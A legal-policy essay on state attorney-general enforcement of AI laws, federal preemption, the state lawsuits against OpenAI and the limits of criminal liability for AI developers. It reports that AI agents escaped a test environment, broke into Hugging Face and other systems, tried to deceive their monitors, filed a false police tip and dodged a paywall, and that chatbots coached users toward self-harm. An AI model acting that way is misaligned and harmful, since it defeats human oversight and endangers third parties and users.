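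Expertise is another advantage, because a specialist unit that sees complaints about many companies can learn what normal safety practice looks like, while a private plaintiff's lawyer may see only one company. Attorneys general can also ignore a harmless late filing, or decide against a lawsuit that would deprive the public of a useful product. A lawyer paid from damages has little reason to consider that loss.

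The same freedom means that a company's legal risk depends partly on elections. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, according to Legal 500, and Lau and colleagues list Texas among five states where Democrats won the post from the other party. The new Texas attorney general will enforce the same act, which prohibits systems built solely to impair constitutional rights. Ferraro and Saber imagine a consumer complaining that a chatbot censors speech, and two attorneys general could easily disagree about whether that complaint deserves an investigation.

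Favoritism by an attorney general affects both deterrence and the chilling effect. A company that expects to be investigated however it behaves, because the attorney general dislikes it, gains little by complying. The expense of answering subpoenas works more like a tax than a penalty, since the company bears it whether or not it breaks the law. A company that the attorney general likes may feel free to break the law.

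Small staffs also make enforcement harder. Colorado's legislature gave its Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year to implement the new act, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 16 hours a week. These figures understate the department's capacity, because the act takes effect halfway through that year and the department has other consumer protection staff. But the department must both write and enforce the rules for every employer, lender and insurer the act covers.

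Finally, attorneys general often have to apply terms that the legislature left vague. Texas does not define a "curable" violation, even though the maximum penalty can rise from $12,000 to $200,000 if a violation is not curable. Colorado lets its attorney general clarify, after a public hearing, what it means to "materially influence" a decision. That is better than leaving companies to guess, because the office commits to an interpretation before it sues anyone.

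Colorado also requires the attorney general to report every year how many cases the office brought and how many cure periods it offered. These reports would help show whether enforcement is uneven. But the requirement expires with the cure period on January 1, 2030, so the legislature will receive only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029.

### The federal challenge

State attorneys general may also lose some of these laws to federal challenges. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds, Broadband Breakfast reported. The order cannot itself cancel a state law, so the department has to persuade a court.

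Colorado's experience shows that a lawsuit can stop enforcement without a ruling on the merits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the Justice Department brought its own suit. Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement. The court agreed on April 27, 2026 (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and its order barred the attorney general from even opening an investigation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order also applies to any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and it covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a further motion that xAI planned to file. The litigation could therefore delay the 2026 act too.

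The Justice Department has also supported companies in their own cases. In August it filed a statement backing xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

In November the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force with a much wider scope, including crimes committed with AI. It has absorbed the earlier task force, along with its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Under the memorandum that created it, the new task force also coordinates the department's civil suits on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, so the challenges to state laws can continue.

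In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's 2024 act is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Uncertainty about preemption weakens deterrence even if the states eventually win. Suppose Larkfield sees a 25% chance that an attorney general would catch it and win if the law survives, but a 40% chance that a court or Congress would block the law first. Its chance of paying a penalty falls to 15%, and the penalty needed to deter it from cancelling the tests rises from $80 million to about $133 million.

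Only Congress could settle the question by statute, and its proposals have become less restrictive of the states. A House draft in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would instead have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the bill preserved generally applicable law, so attorneys general could have continued to bring consumer protection cases against AI companies.

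Lori Trahan's November outline would turn the bill into a federal minimum that states could exceed, but it may be difficult to tell whether a state law does. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, it would replace California's 15-day deadline. But a state law with a slower deadline and a broader definition of an incident might be stronger in some cases and weaker in others. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

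In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to prohibit preemption of state laws and to preserve state officials' authority to enforce federal AI protections as well as state ones, according to Crowell & Moring. If Congress agreed, attorneys general in states with no frontier AI law could also take developers to court over safety testing and incident reports.

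## What have attorneys general sued AI developers for so far?

By early December 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Ten of them mainly accuse the company of misleading the public about a chatbot that harms its users. California's suit instead concerns models that OpenAI was still testing. All eleven states rely at least partly on general consumer protection law, and no court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI broke it.

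The table compares the main state cases with a private lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in California.

| | Florida | Eight other states | California | Advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | June 1 | October 14 | November 16 | November 12 |
| Defendants | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Main legal basis | Consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance | Consumer protection, with other claims in some states | Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance | UCL |
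| Civil penalties sought | Up to $10,000 per violation | Yes, under each state's law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | None |
| Limits sought on building models | No new models without independent approval | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | Monitoring and secure test environments | A halt to further development |

### From warning letters to subpoenas

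Attorneys general began by sending letters. In December 2025, 42 of them urged companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to strengthen their chatbots' safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. They cited at least six deaths allegedly linked to chatbots, two of them teenage suicides. A letter has no legal force, but a company that has received one will find it harder to argue in court that it did not know about the danger.

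By June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI. New York's attorney general served a subpoena on June 12 for documents about advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies, as Stan reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI said it would cooperate. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days earlier. Because a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about significant legal risks, the investigation could hurt OpenAI before anyone proved a violation.

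California has been investigating xAI since January over sexual images that its Grok model produced of people without their consent, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's began asking OpenAI about its cyberattack on Hugging Face. The attack later became the main subject of California's lawsuit.

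### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the suit after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting. The suit contains ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful" conduct.

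In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. He wants OpenAI to stop developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and keep the chatbot from encouraging users to prolong their conversations, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

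Altman had publicly called for the AI industry to slow down, so Uthmeier told the court that the defendants themselves had endorsed the injunction, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). But a company can support an industry-wide slowdown without agreeing to stop alone. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, saying the company wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

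Three days before Uthmeier filed his request, OpenAI had also announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause weakens the case for an emergency order, although it shows that OpenAI can stop training for a while. A voluntary pause gives Floridians less protection than an injunction, because OpenAI decides when to end it.

The Florida court may also hesitate to control model development that takes place mostly outside the state and affects customers everywhere. It can more easily justify restrictions on how OpenAI treats children in Florida. The judge had apparently not ruled by late October.

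### The eight suits of October 14

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, helped users plan violence and coached some, including teenagers, to harm themselves.

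Most of these allegations concern either deception or unfairness. According to Zweifel-Keegan's summary of the complaint, Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by making false statements about safety and hiding design features that foster dependence. The state alleges that the product is unfair because OpenAI tested it inadequately, did too little to check users' ages, and let it give unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. It also treats the failure to secure test environments as deception because OpenAI allegedly hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

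Deception and unfairness claims create different incentives. Deception is relatively simple to prove, because the state compares what the company said with what was true. But a company can reduce its risk by saying less about safety, without changing its product. An unfairness claim concerns the product's design, so saying less doesn't protect the company. However, a court has to decide how much testing is enough, and uncertainty about its decision may make companies too cautious.

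Some states added claims under their own laws. Arkansas alleges negligence, defective design, and violations of its children's privacy act. Montana alleges that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise locations without consent. Iowa is seeking larger penalties based on harm to older residents. Nebraska cites its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

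Zweifel-Keegan writes that filing separately lets each attorney general present the case to a local jury. It also means that OpenAI could win seven cases and still have to change ChatGPT because it lost the eighth. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the Republican White House's opposition to state AI laws has not prevented these suits. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules".

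The states' most ambitious demand is a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A judge would struggle to enforce this, because court orders normally have to describe the forbidden conduct in reasonable detail and there is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values. A strict reading of the order would stop the work altogether, since no company could meet the condition, while a loose reading would let OpenAI certify itself. Florida's demand for independent approval is easier to check, but somebody would still have to choose the approver and the standard.

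Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in late October, also under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Suing under that law has an advantage over using the state's new AI act, which would require proof that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to encourage self-harm.

### California and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

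California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, after announcing an investigation in September and serving a subpoena on October 1. He already had some influence over the company because in 2025 he had cleared its corporate restructuring in exchange for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

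In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He also alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The unfair competition claim is largely about deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Bonta alleges that the company removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The UCL prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in criminal law. In California courts, the state has to show that the public was likely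 to be deceived, but not that the company intended this. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", but he could probably win without proving it.

He also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a community's safety or rights, such as pollution or a blocked road. Here the community is potentially anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

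A nuisance claim suits a danger that has not yet caused a disaster, because its main purpose is to end the nuisance. The Hugging Face attack is over, though, so California has to show that the danger continues. Bonta points to similar incidents discovered later, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own systems. OpenAI can reply that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

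Courts have disagreed about extending nuisance law to modern industries. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring former makers of lead paint to pay for its removal from older homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a drug company's sale of opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs when they caused harm. California has a better argument on control, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

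### From $200,000 to billions

Bonta wants an injunction, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, disgorgement of profits, and civil penalties. The injunction would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The penalties look small at first. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, describes at least 80 "other cyber incidents", but International Business Times UK notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself and not separately confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be:

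80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That applies to each defendant, so the two named companies, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, could owe $400,000 together. OpenAI's revenue is close to $70 billion a year, or about $400,000 every three minutes.

But a court might count very differently, because the UCL does not define what a single violation is. The California Department of Justice's earlier complaint in *People v. Hyundai* describes the penalties as mandatory "for each act of unfair competition", and courts decide case by case what counts as an act. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about encyclopedia sales under the closely related false advertising law, the California Supreme Court based the number of violations on how many people heard the sales pitch, not on how many false claims it contained. An appeal court reasoned in *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979) that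 a misleading newspaper advertisement could count as one violation for each person who read it.

This method can lead to very large penalties. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

The table applies three ways of counting to OpenAI. The number of readers is invented.

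| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading statement about safety | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

Counting readers would make sense only for misleading statements, and the state would have to show how many Californians saw them. Judges also rarely need to impose a penalty close to the maximum. They must consider how serious and persistent the violations were, whether they were wilful, and the defendant's net worth, and the Constitution prohibits excessive fines. At $25 per reader, 1% of the maximum, a million readers would produce a penalty of $25 million.

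The UCL may be a stronger deterrent than SB 53 in some cases, even though SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times higher. The UCL is stronger against a false statement that reached many people, but much weaker against a single cancelled test that nobody outside the company heard about. The range of possible penalties also makes it hard for a company to know how much it could owe.

Disgorgement takes away the company's gains, but alone it would not deter a company that expects to escape detection. If Larkfield only had to give up the $20 million it saved by cancelling its tests, a 25% chance of being caught would still leave it $15 million ahead on average, so disgorgement has to come with a penalty. California may also struggle to show which of OpenAI's profits came from unsafe testing, especially if the models were not yet on sale.

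An injunction could easily cost OpenAI more than the smaller penalties. If a court order delayed a new model by two months and reduced the company's revenue by 1% during that time, OpenAI would lose about $117 million in revenue, nearly 300 times the $400,000 penalty.

### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53, although Bonta's office is responsible for enforcing that law. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* do not mention SB 53 either. In 2025 Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" as it prepared to enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California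 Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

California could still use a violation of SB 53 to help prove unfair competition, because the UCL treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

But SB 53 fits the Hugging Face incident poorly, because the attack apparently injured nobody and the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, so a few of the 80 incidents might still qualify. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed any.

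The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies comes closer to what SB 53 covers, but California would have to show that the broken promise was in the company's published safety plan. The UCL covers promises made anywhere, including some from before SB 53 took effect, and has no exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Unlike SB 53, it also authorises injunctions.

The risk of preemption may be another reason for the choice. A case based on the UCL would probably survive even if a court or Congress blocked SB 53, because the UCL applies to every business in California.

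California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 against any developer in the law's first eleven months. Developers may be complying, or their violations may be hard to detect. Prosecutors may also prefer a law whose limits courts have already tested, as Bonta's use of the UCL suggests.

### Has California singled out OpenAI?

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and its stronger safeguards.

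Other companies have had incidents too. The advocacy groups' complaint cites reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police and that another bypassed a paywall to obtain Georgia's vote count data. These incidents do not give OpenAI much of a legal defence, since one company's violations do not excuse another's. California also makes allegations specific to OpenAI, including that it missed warning signs for weeks before the attack.

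Pusateri's objection is stronger as a point about incentives. If only OpenAI has to pay for more secure testing, its rivals gain time and money. Much of the evidence against OpenAI, including the figure of 80 incidents, also comes from OpenAI. A company that looks for losses of control and reports them may appear more dangerous than one that does not look. Bonta answers that OpenAI disclosed too little, but other developers may conclude that they should keep fewer records. A court could reduce this risk by imposing smaller penalties for incidents that a company promptly disclosed and larger ones for incidents it hid.

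California had financial reasons not to sue OpenAI. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that the state's dependence on AI companies does not prevent enforcement, although that dependence might still affect what settlement he accepts.

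### The private suit against five developers

Four days before California filed its suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. Because their suit names five companies, it avoids the objection that the plaintiff singled one out. The groups want the court to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

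Private plaintiffs also rely on the UCL, but unlike the state, they cannot collect civil penalties. Since a 2004 ballot measure, they have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which Bonta does not have to do. The California Supreme Court made this easier for advocacy groups in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which allowed an organisation to count staff time it had diverted to respond to the practice.

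Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by publicly describing its testing as safe. By contrast, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed on behalf of the groups, argues that the companies' executives were right when they described AI as dangerous. It quotes, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

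If courts treat such warnings as grounds for an injunction, executives may stop giving them. Companies that sell shares are less free to stay quiet, because they must disclose serious risks to investors. In its filing for a stock market listing, which the groups quote, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This warning supports Shavell's case for safety rules when a company could not pay for the harm.

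Even so, the groups will probably struggle to get a general freeze. They would be asking one judge to settle national policy based on contested predictions, and California courts sometimes decline to use the UCL to decide complex economic questions. Bonta's request for monitoring and secure test environments is narrower and would be easier to supervise.

The UCL could also give private groups a way to enforce SB 53, which does not let them sue a developer for violating its safety plan. California courts have allowed UCL plaintiffs to rely on other statutes that give them no right to sue. If courts applied the same reasoning to SB 53, a group that had lost money or property, as the UCL requires, could ask a court to order a developer to follow its plan, even if the attorney general had decided not to act.

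## Can an AI developer be prosecuted under existing criminal law?

The lawsuits against OpenAI are civil, so none of them can end in a conviction. Two of the attorneys general who sued the company have also opened criminal investigations. Florida's James Uthmeier is investigating ChatGPT's role in a mass shooting, and Arizona's Kris Mayes is investigating reports that AI agents have entered banks' systems. Neither appears to have charged a company as of early December 2026.

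Prosecutors can charge an AI developer, like any other company, when an employee commits a crime on its behalf. Charging one is much harder when a model did the harmful act and no employee intended it. Prosecutors may face this problem in both investigations.

### How a company commits a crime

Under federal law, a company is criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit on the job and in its interest. The Supreme Court approved this rule in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates on rail freight. Prosecutors must prove the employee's mental state (*mens rea*) as well as the act. A company may be liable even if it had banned the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though the purchasing agent who threatened a supplier had acted against his manager's instructions.

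Knowledge can also be spread across several people. Suppose one Larkfield engineer knows that the company's test servers can reach the internet, and another knows that the new model tries to escape from tests. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to find an intent to do wrong by combining the states of mind of employees who each meant no harm.

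Arizona's narrower rule, which for most felonies depends only on directors and senior managers, includes conduct that they "recklessly tolerated". This could matter a great deal for AI, because a manager can tolerate a danger without ordering anyone to act.

### When no employee intended the act

Criminal law treats software as a tool. If a Larkfield engineer tells a model to break into a bank, he has committed the crime as if he had typed the commands himself. But if he asks the model to collect data on interest rates, and it breaks into the bank because that is the quickest way to finish the task, he did not intend the break-in, and the law does not recognise the model as a person capable of intent. A court ordinarily holds a company criminally liable by attributing an employee's crime to it, and here no Larkfield employee has committed one.

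Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that courts should sometimes treat a company's algorithms as part of its mind, so that it could not avoid liability by replacing employees with software. This would remove an incentive to automate the riskiest work, but courts could then convict a company of something that nobody there could have foreseen.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch found that a coherent case for punishing the AI itself was possible, but they rejected the idea because it would be costly and require radical legal changes. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

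Under existing law, prosecutors have to focus on what people did before the model acted, or on what they said afterwards.

| Possible charge | What a person at the company must have done | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal computer crime | Intentionally entered or damaged a computer without permission | Engineers usually want the model to stay inside the test |
| Crime of recklessness | Knowingly ignored a serious risk | Most such crimes require death, injury or physical danger |
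| Aiding someone else's crime | Helped, intending that the crime happen | Employees rarely know what a user is planning |
| False statement to officials | Knowingly lied about something important | Proving that the speaker knew the truth |

### Computer crime and recklessness

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information or cause damage. It also punishes people who send code intending to cause damage. Recklessness about the damage can be enough, but only if the person accessed the computer intentionally.

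*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows why this matters for escaped AI agents. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet far faster than he expected and disabled many computers. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no permission to use.

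An AI developer has a better defence than Morris if its engineers meant the agents to stay in the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only from Hugging Face. The defence would be much weaker if an engineer had noticed the escape and kept the agents running. It would also be weaker if managers had suspected an escape and deliberately avoided checking, because courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though carelessly missing a warning sign is not enough.

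Recklessness suits these cases better, because a manager can be reckless about what a model will do without wanting it to happen. In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it, in a way that departs grossly from how a reasonable person would behave. Managers may truthfully say they never expected their company's agents to escape the first time, but after more than 80 reported losses of control, OpenAI's managers would find that hard to say about the next escape.

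Most crimes of recklessness, such as manslaughter, concern physical harm to people. If a rogue AI agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, prosecutors might bring a manslaughter charge against a manager who had known about the risk. They could not bring that charge if the agent had only copied files.

### Arizona's investigation

Arizona's computer-tampering statute could fill this gap because, unusually, it covers people who recklessly disrupt computer services without authority. Combined with the rule on conduct that senior managers recklessly tolerate, it might allow a case against a company even if no employee intended the intrusion. The state would still have to prove a disruption, and an agent that only read a bank's files might not have caused one.

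Mayes has not said whether she is considering this statute. On November 18, two days after California sued OpenAI, she told a press conference in Chicago that her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation concerns the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). A Reuters report published by NDTV adds that her office was examining whether companies were committing ongoing violations of Arizona law, and that an investigation doesn't necessarily lead to charges.

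Mayes refused to name the other companies or the banks her office had contacted, or to say how the banks had responded. The reports also do not say what the agents did inside the banks, whether anyone lost money, or how she learned about it. The word "apparent" suggests that she was not certain of the facts. Her October suit against OpenAI, described in the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, is a separate civil case.

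The missing facts could decide the legal question. According to the same Reuters report, large banks have been blocking outside AI agents that log in to customers' accounts and make transactions. If Mayes is concerned about agents that did this with customers' permission, the developer's managers may have known what the agents were doing. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers Arizona held that a company broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. That was a civil case, but prosecutors enforce the same statute. If the agents instead escaped from a test and broke in, the state would have the same difficulty with intent as in the Hugging Face case.

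### Florida and the university shooting

Florida's investigation concerns a crime that a human committed. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with killing two people and wounding others at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. Uthmeier announced an investigation of ChatGPT on April 9, 2026, but his office would not initially say whether it was civil or criminal, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). On April 21, he confirmed that the Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

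Florida's criminal investigation into OpenAI is based on the theory that ChatGPT helped Ikner carry out the FSU shooting. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Uthmeier said ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person. Ikner allegedly asked it which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

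An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT gave factual information that anyone could find on the internet and did not encourage the attack, according to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect*. The company also says that after the shooting it found an account it believed was Ikner's and gave the information to the police.

Uthmeier's comparison with a person is of limited help to the state, because Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have consciously intended that the crime be committed. A librarian who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest has not aided a murder. Someone who followed the whole conversation might have understood the plan, because the chat logs reportedly include a question, asked three minutes before the attack, about how to take the safety off a shotgun. Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones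 penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) also mentions references to how media attention depends on the number of victims. But understanding a plan is different from intending it to succeed, and the law does not count a chatbot's understanding anyway. The state would need to show that an OpenAI employee had that intent, and nobody has publicly alleged that one did.

The state's subpoena suggests that prosecutors are looking for individuals to hold responsible. It asked OpenAI for its policies on threats of violence and cooperation with the police, along with organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Uthmeier said that his office would examine "who knew what, designed what or should have done more". But failing to do more when one should have is negligence, which isn't enough to make someone an accomplice.

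WLRN reports that the attacker in a February 2026 shooting in British Columbia had told ChatGPT about the plan, and that OpenAI had banned the account the previous June without notifying the authorities. If employees reviewed the account, people at the company may have known about the danger. Even then, staying silent is not usually aiding a crime unless the law imposes a duty to speak. In a private suit over the Florida shooting, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known Ikner's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

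Prosecutors could instead consider manslaughter by "culpable negligence", which in Florida means something close to recklessness and does not require wanting to help the killer. They would have to prove that OpenAI's managers consciously accepted a serious risk to life and that their decisions caused the deaths, even though Ikner chose to shoot. In 1999, Florida prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over a plane crash that killed 110 people. The case ended when the company pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste.

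The investigation has expanded to include the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students in April 2026. Three days before the killings, the man accused of them asked ChatGPT how to dispose of a human body, according to court records reported by Infobae. In September, Uthmeier said he would issue more subpoenas within ten days. He won a full term in November, according to CBS News' *James Uthmeier wins Florida attorney general race, defeating Jose Javier Rodriguez*, so he will decide whether to bring charges.

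The prosecution of Ikner may complicate that decision. His lawyers have asked the court to order the state to disclose everything it has gathered about OpenAI, including anything that could help him on guilt or punishment, and both sides argued over OpenAI evidence on December 1, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. The state is seeking the death penalty, and his trial is due to start in June 2027. The stronger the state's evidence that ChatGPT guided Ikner, the more his lawyers can use it to argue for a lighter sentence. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to wait until his trial is over.

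### Lying to officials

False-statement laws are the easiest criminal laws to apply to an AI developer, because a person makes the statement. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency faces up to five years in prison. The statement usually does not have to be made under oath. New York makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information, and a felony if the person intends to defraud the state.

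These laws partly replace the perjury clause that California removed from SB 1047. Suppose Larkfield's head of safety reads logs showing that a model left its test environment, then writes in an incident report under New York's RAISE Act that it never did. The company could owe a civil penalty, and prosecutors could probably charge the head of safety personally.

An engineer who deletes the logs to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to five for the false statement. Prosecutors could prove both crimes without showing that anybody intended the escape.

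The weakness of this approach is that it punishes lying but not dangerous conduct. A company that runs reckless tests and reports every accident honestly has committed neither crime. A company that refuses to answer questions has also committed neither, although a court can order it to respond to a subpoena.

### New crimes for AI developers

Some politicians want to solve the problem of intent by creating new crimes. In December 2025 Tennessee state senator Becky Massey introduced SB 1493, which would make it a Class A felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to "knowingly train" AI to do certain things. Some of the prohibitions are easy to defend, such as those on training AI to encourage suicide or homicide. But the bill would also prohibit training AI to simulate a human being, act as a companion or provide emotional support.

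Because the bill applies to the act of training, prosecutors would not need to prove that a developer intended to harm any particular user. The *mens rea* requirement of knowledge would protect developers from prosecution over suicide, because few would knowingly train a model to encourage it. It would offer very little protection against prosecution for training a model to simulate a human being, because everyone who trains a chatbot to hold a conversation knows that it will sound like a person.

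*Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (National Law Review, 2026) makes this criticism and argues that companies would have to withdraw widely used products or risk prosecution. It also warns that developers rarely control how others adapt their models. That objection is weaker, because a developer does not knowingly train a model to behave in ways that someone else adds later.

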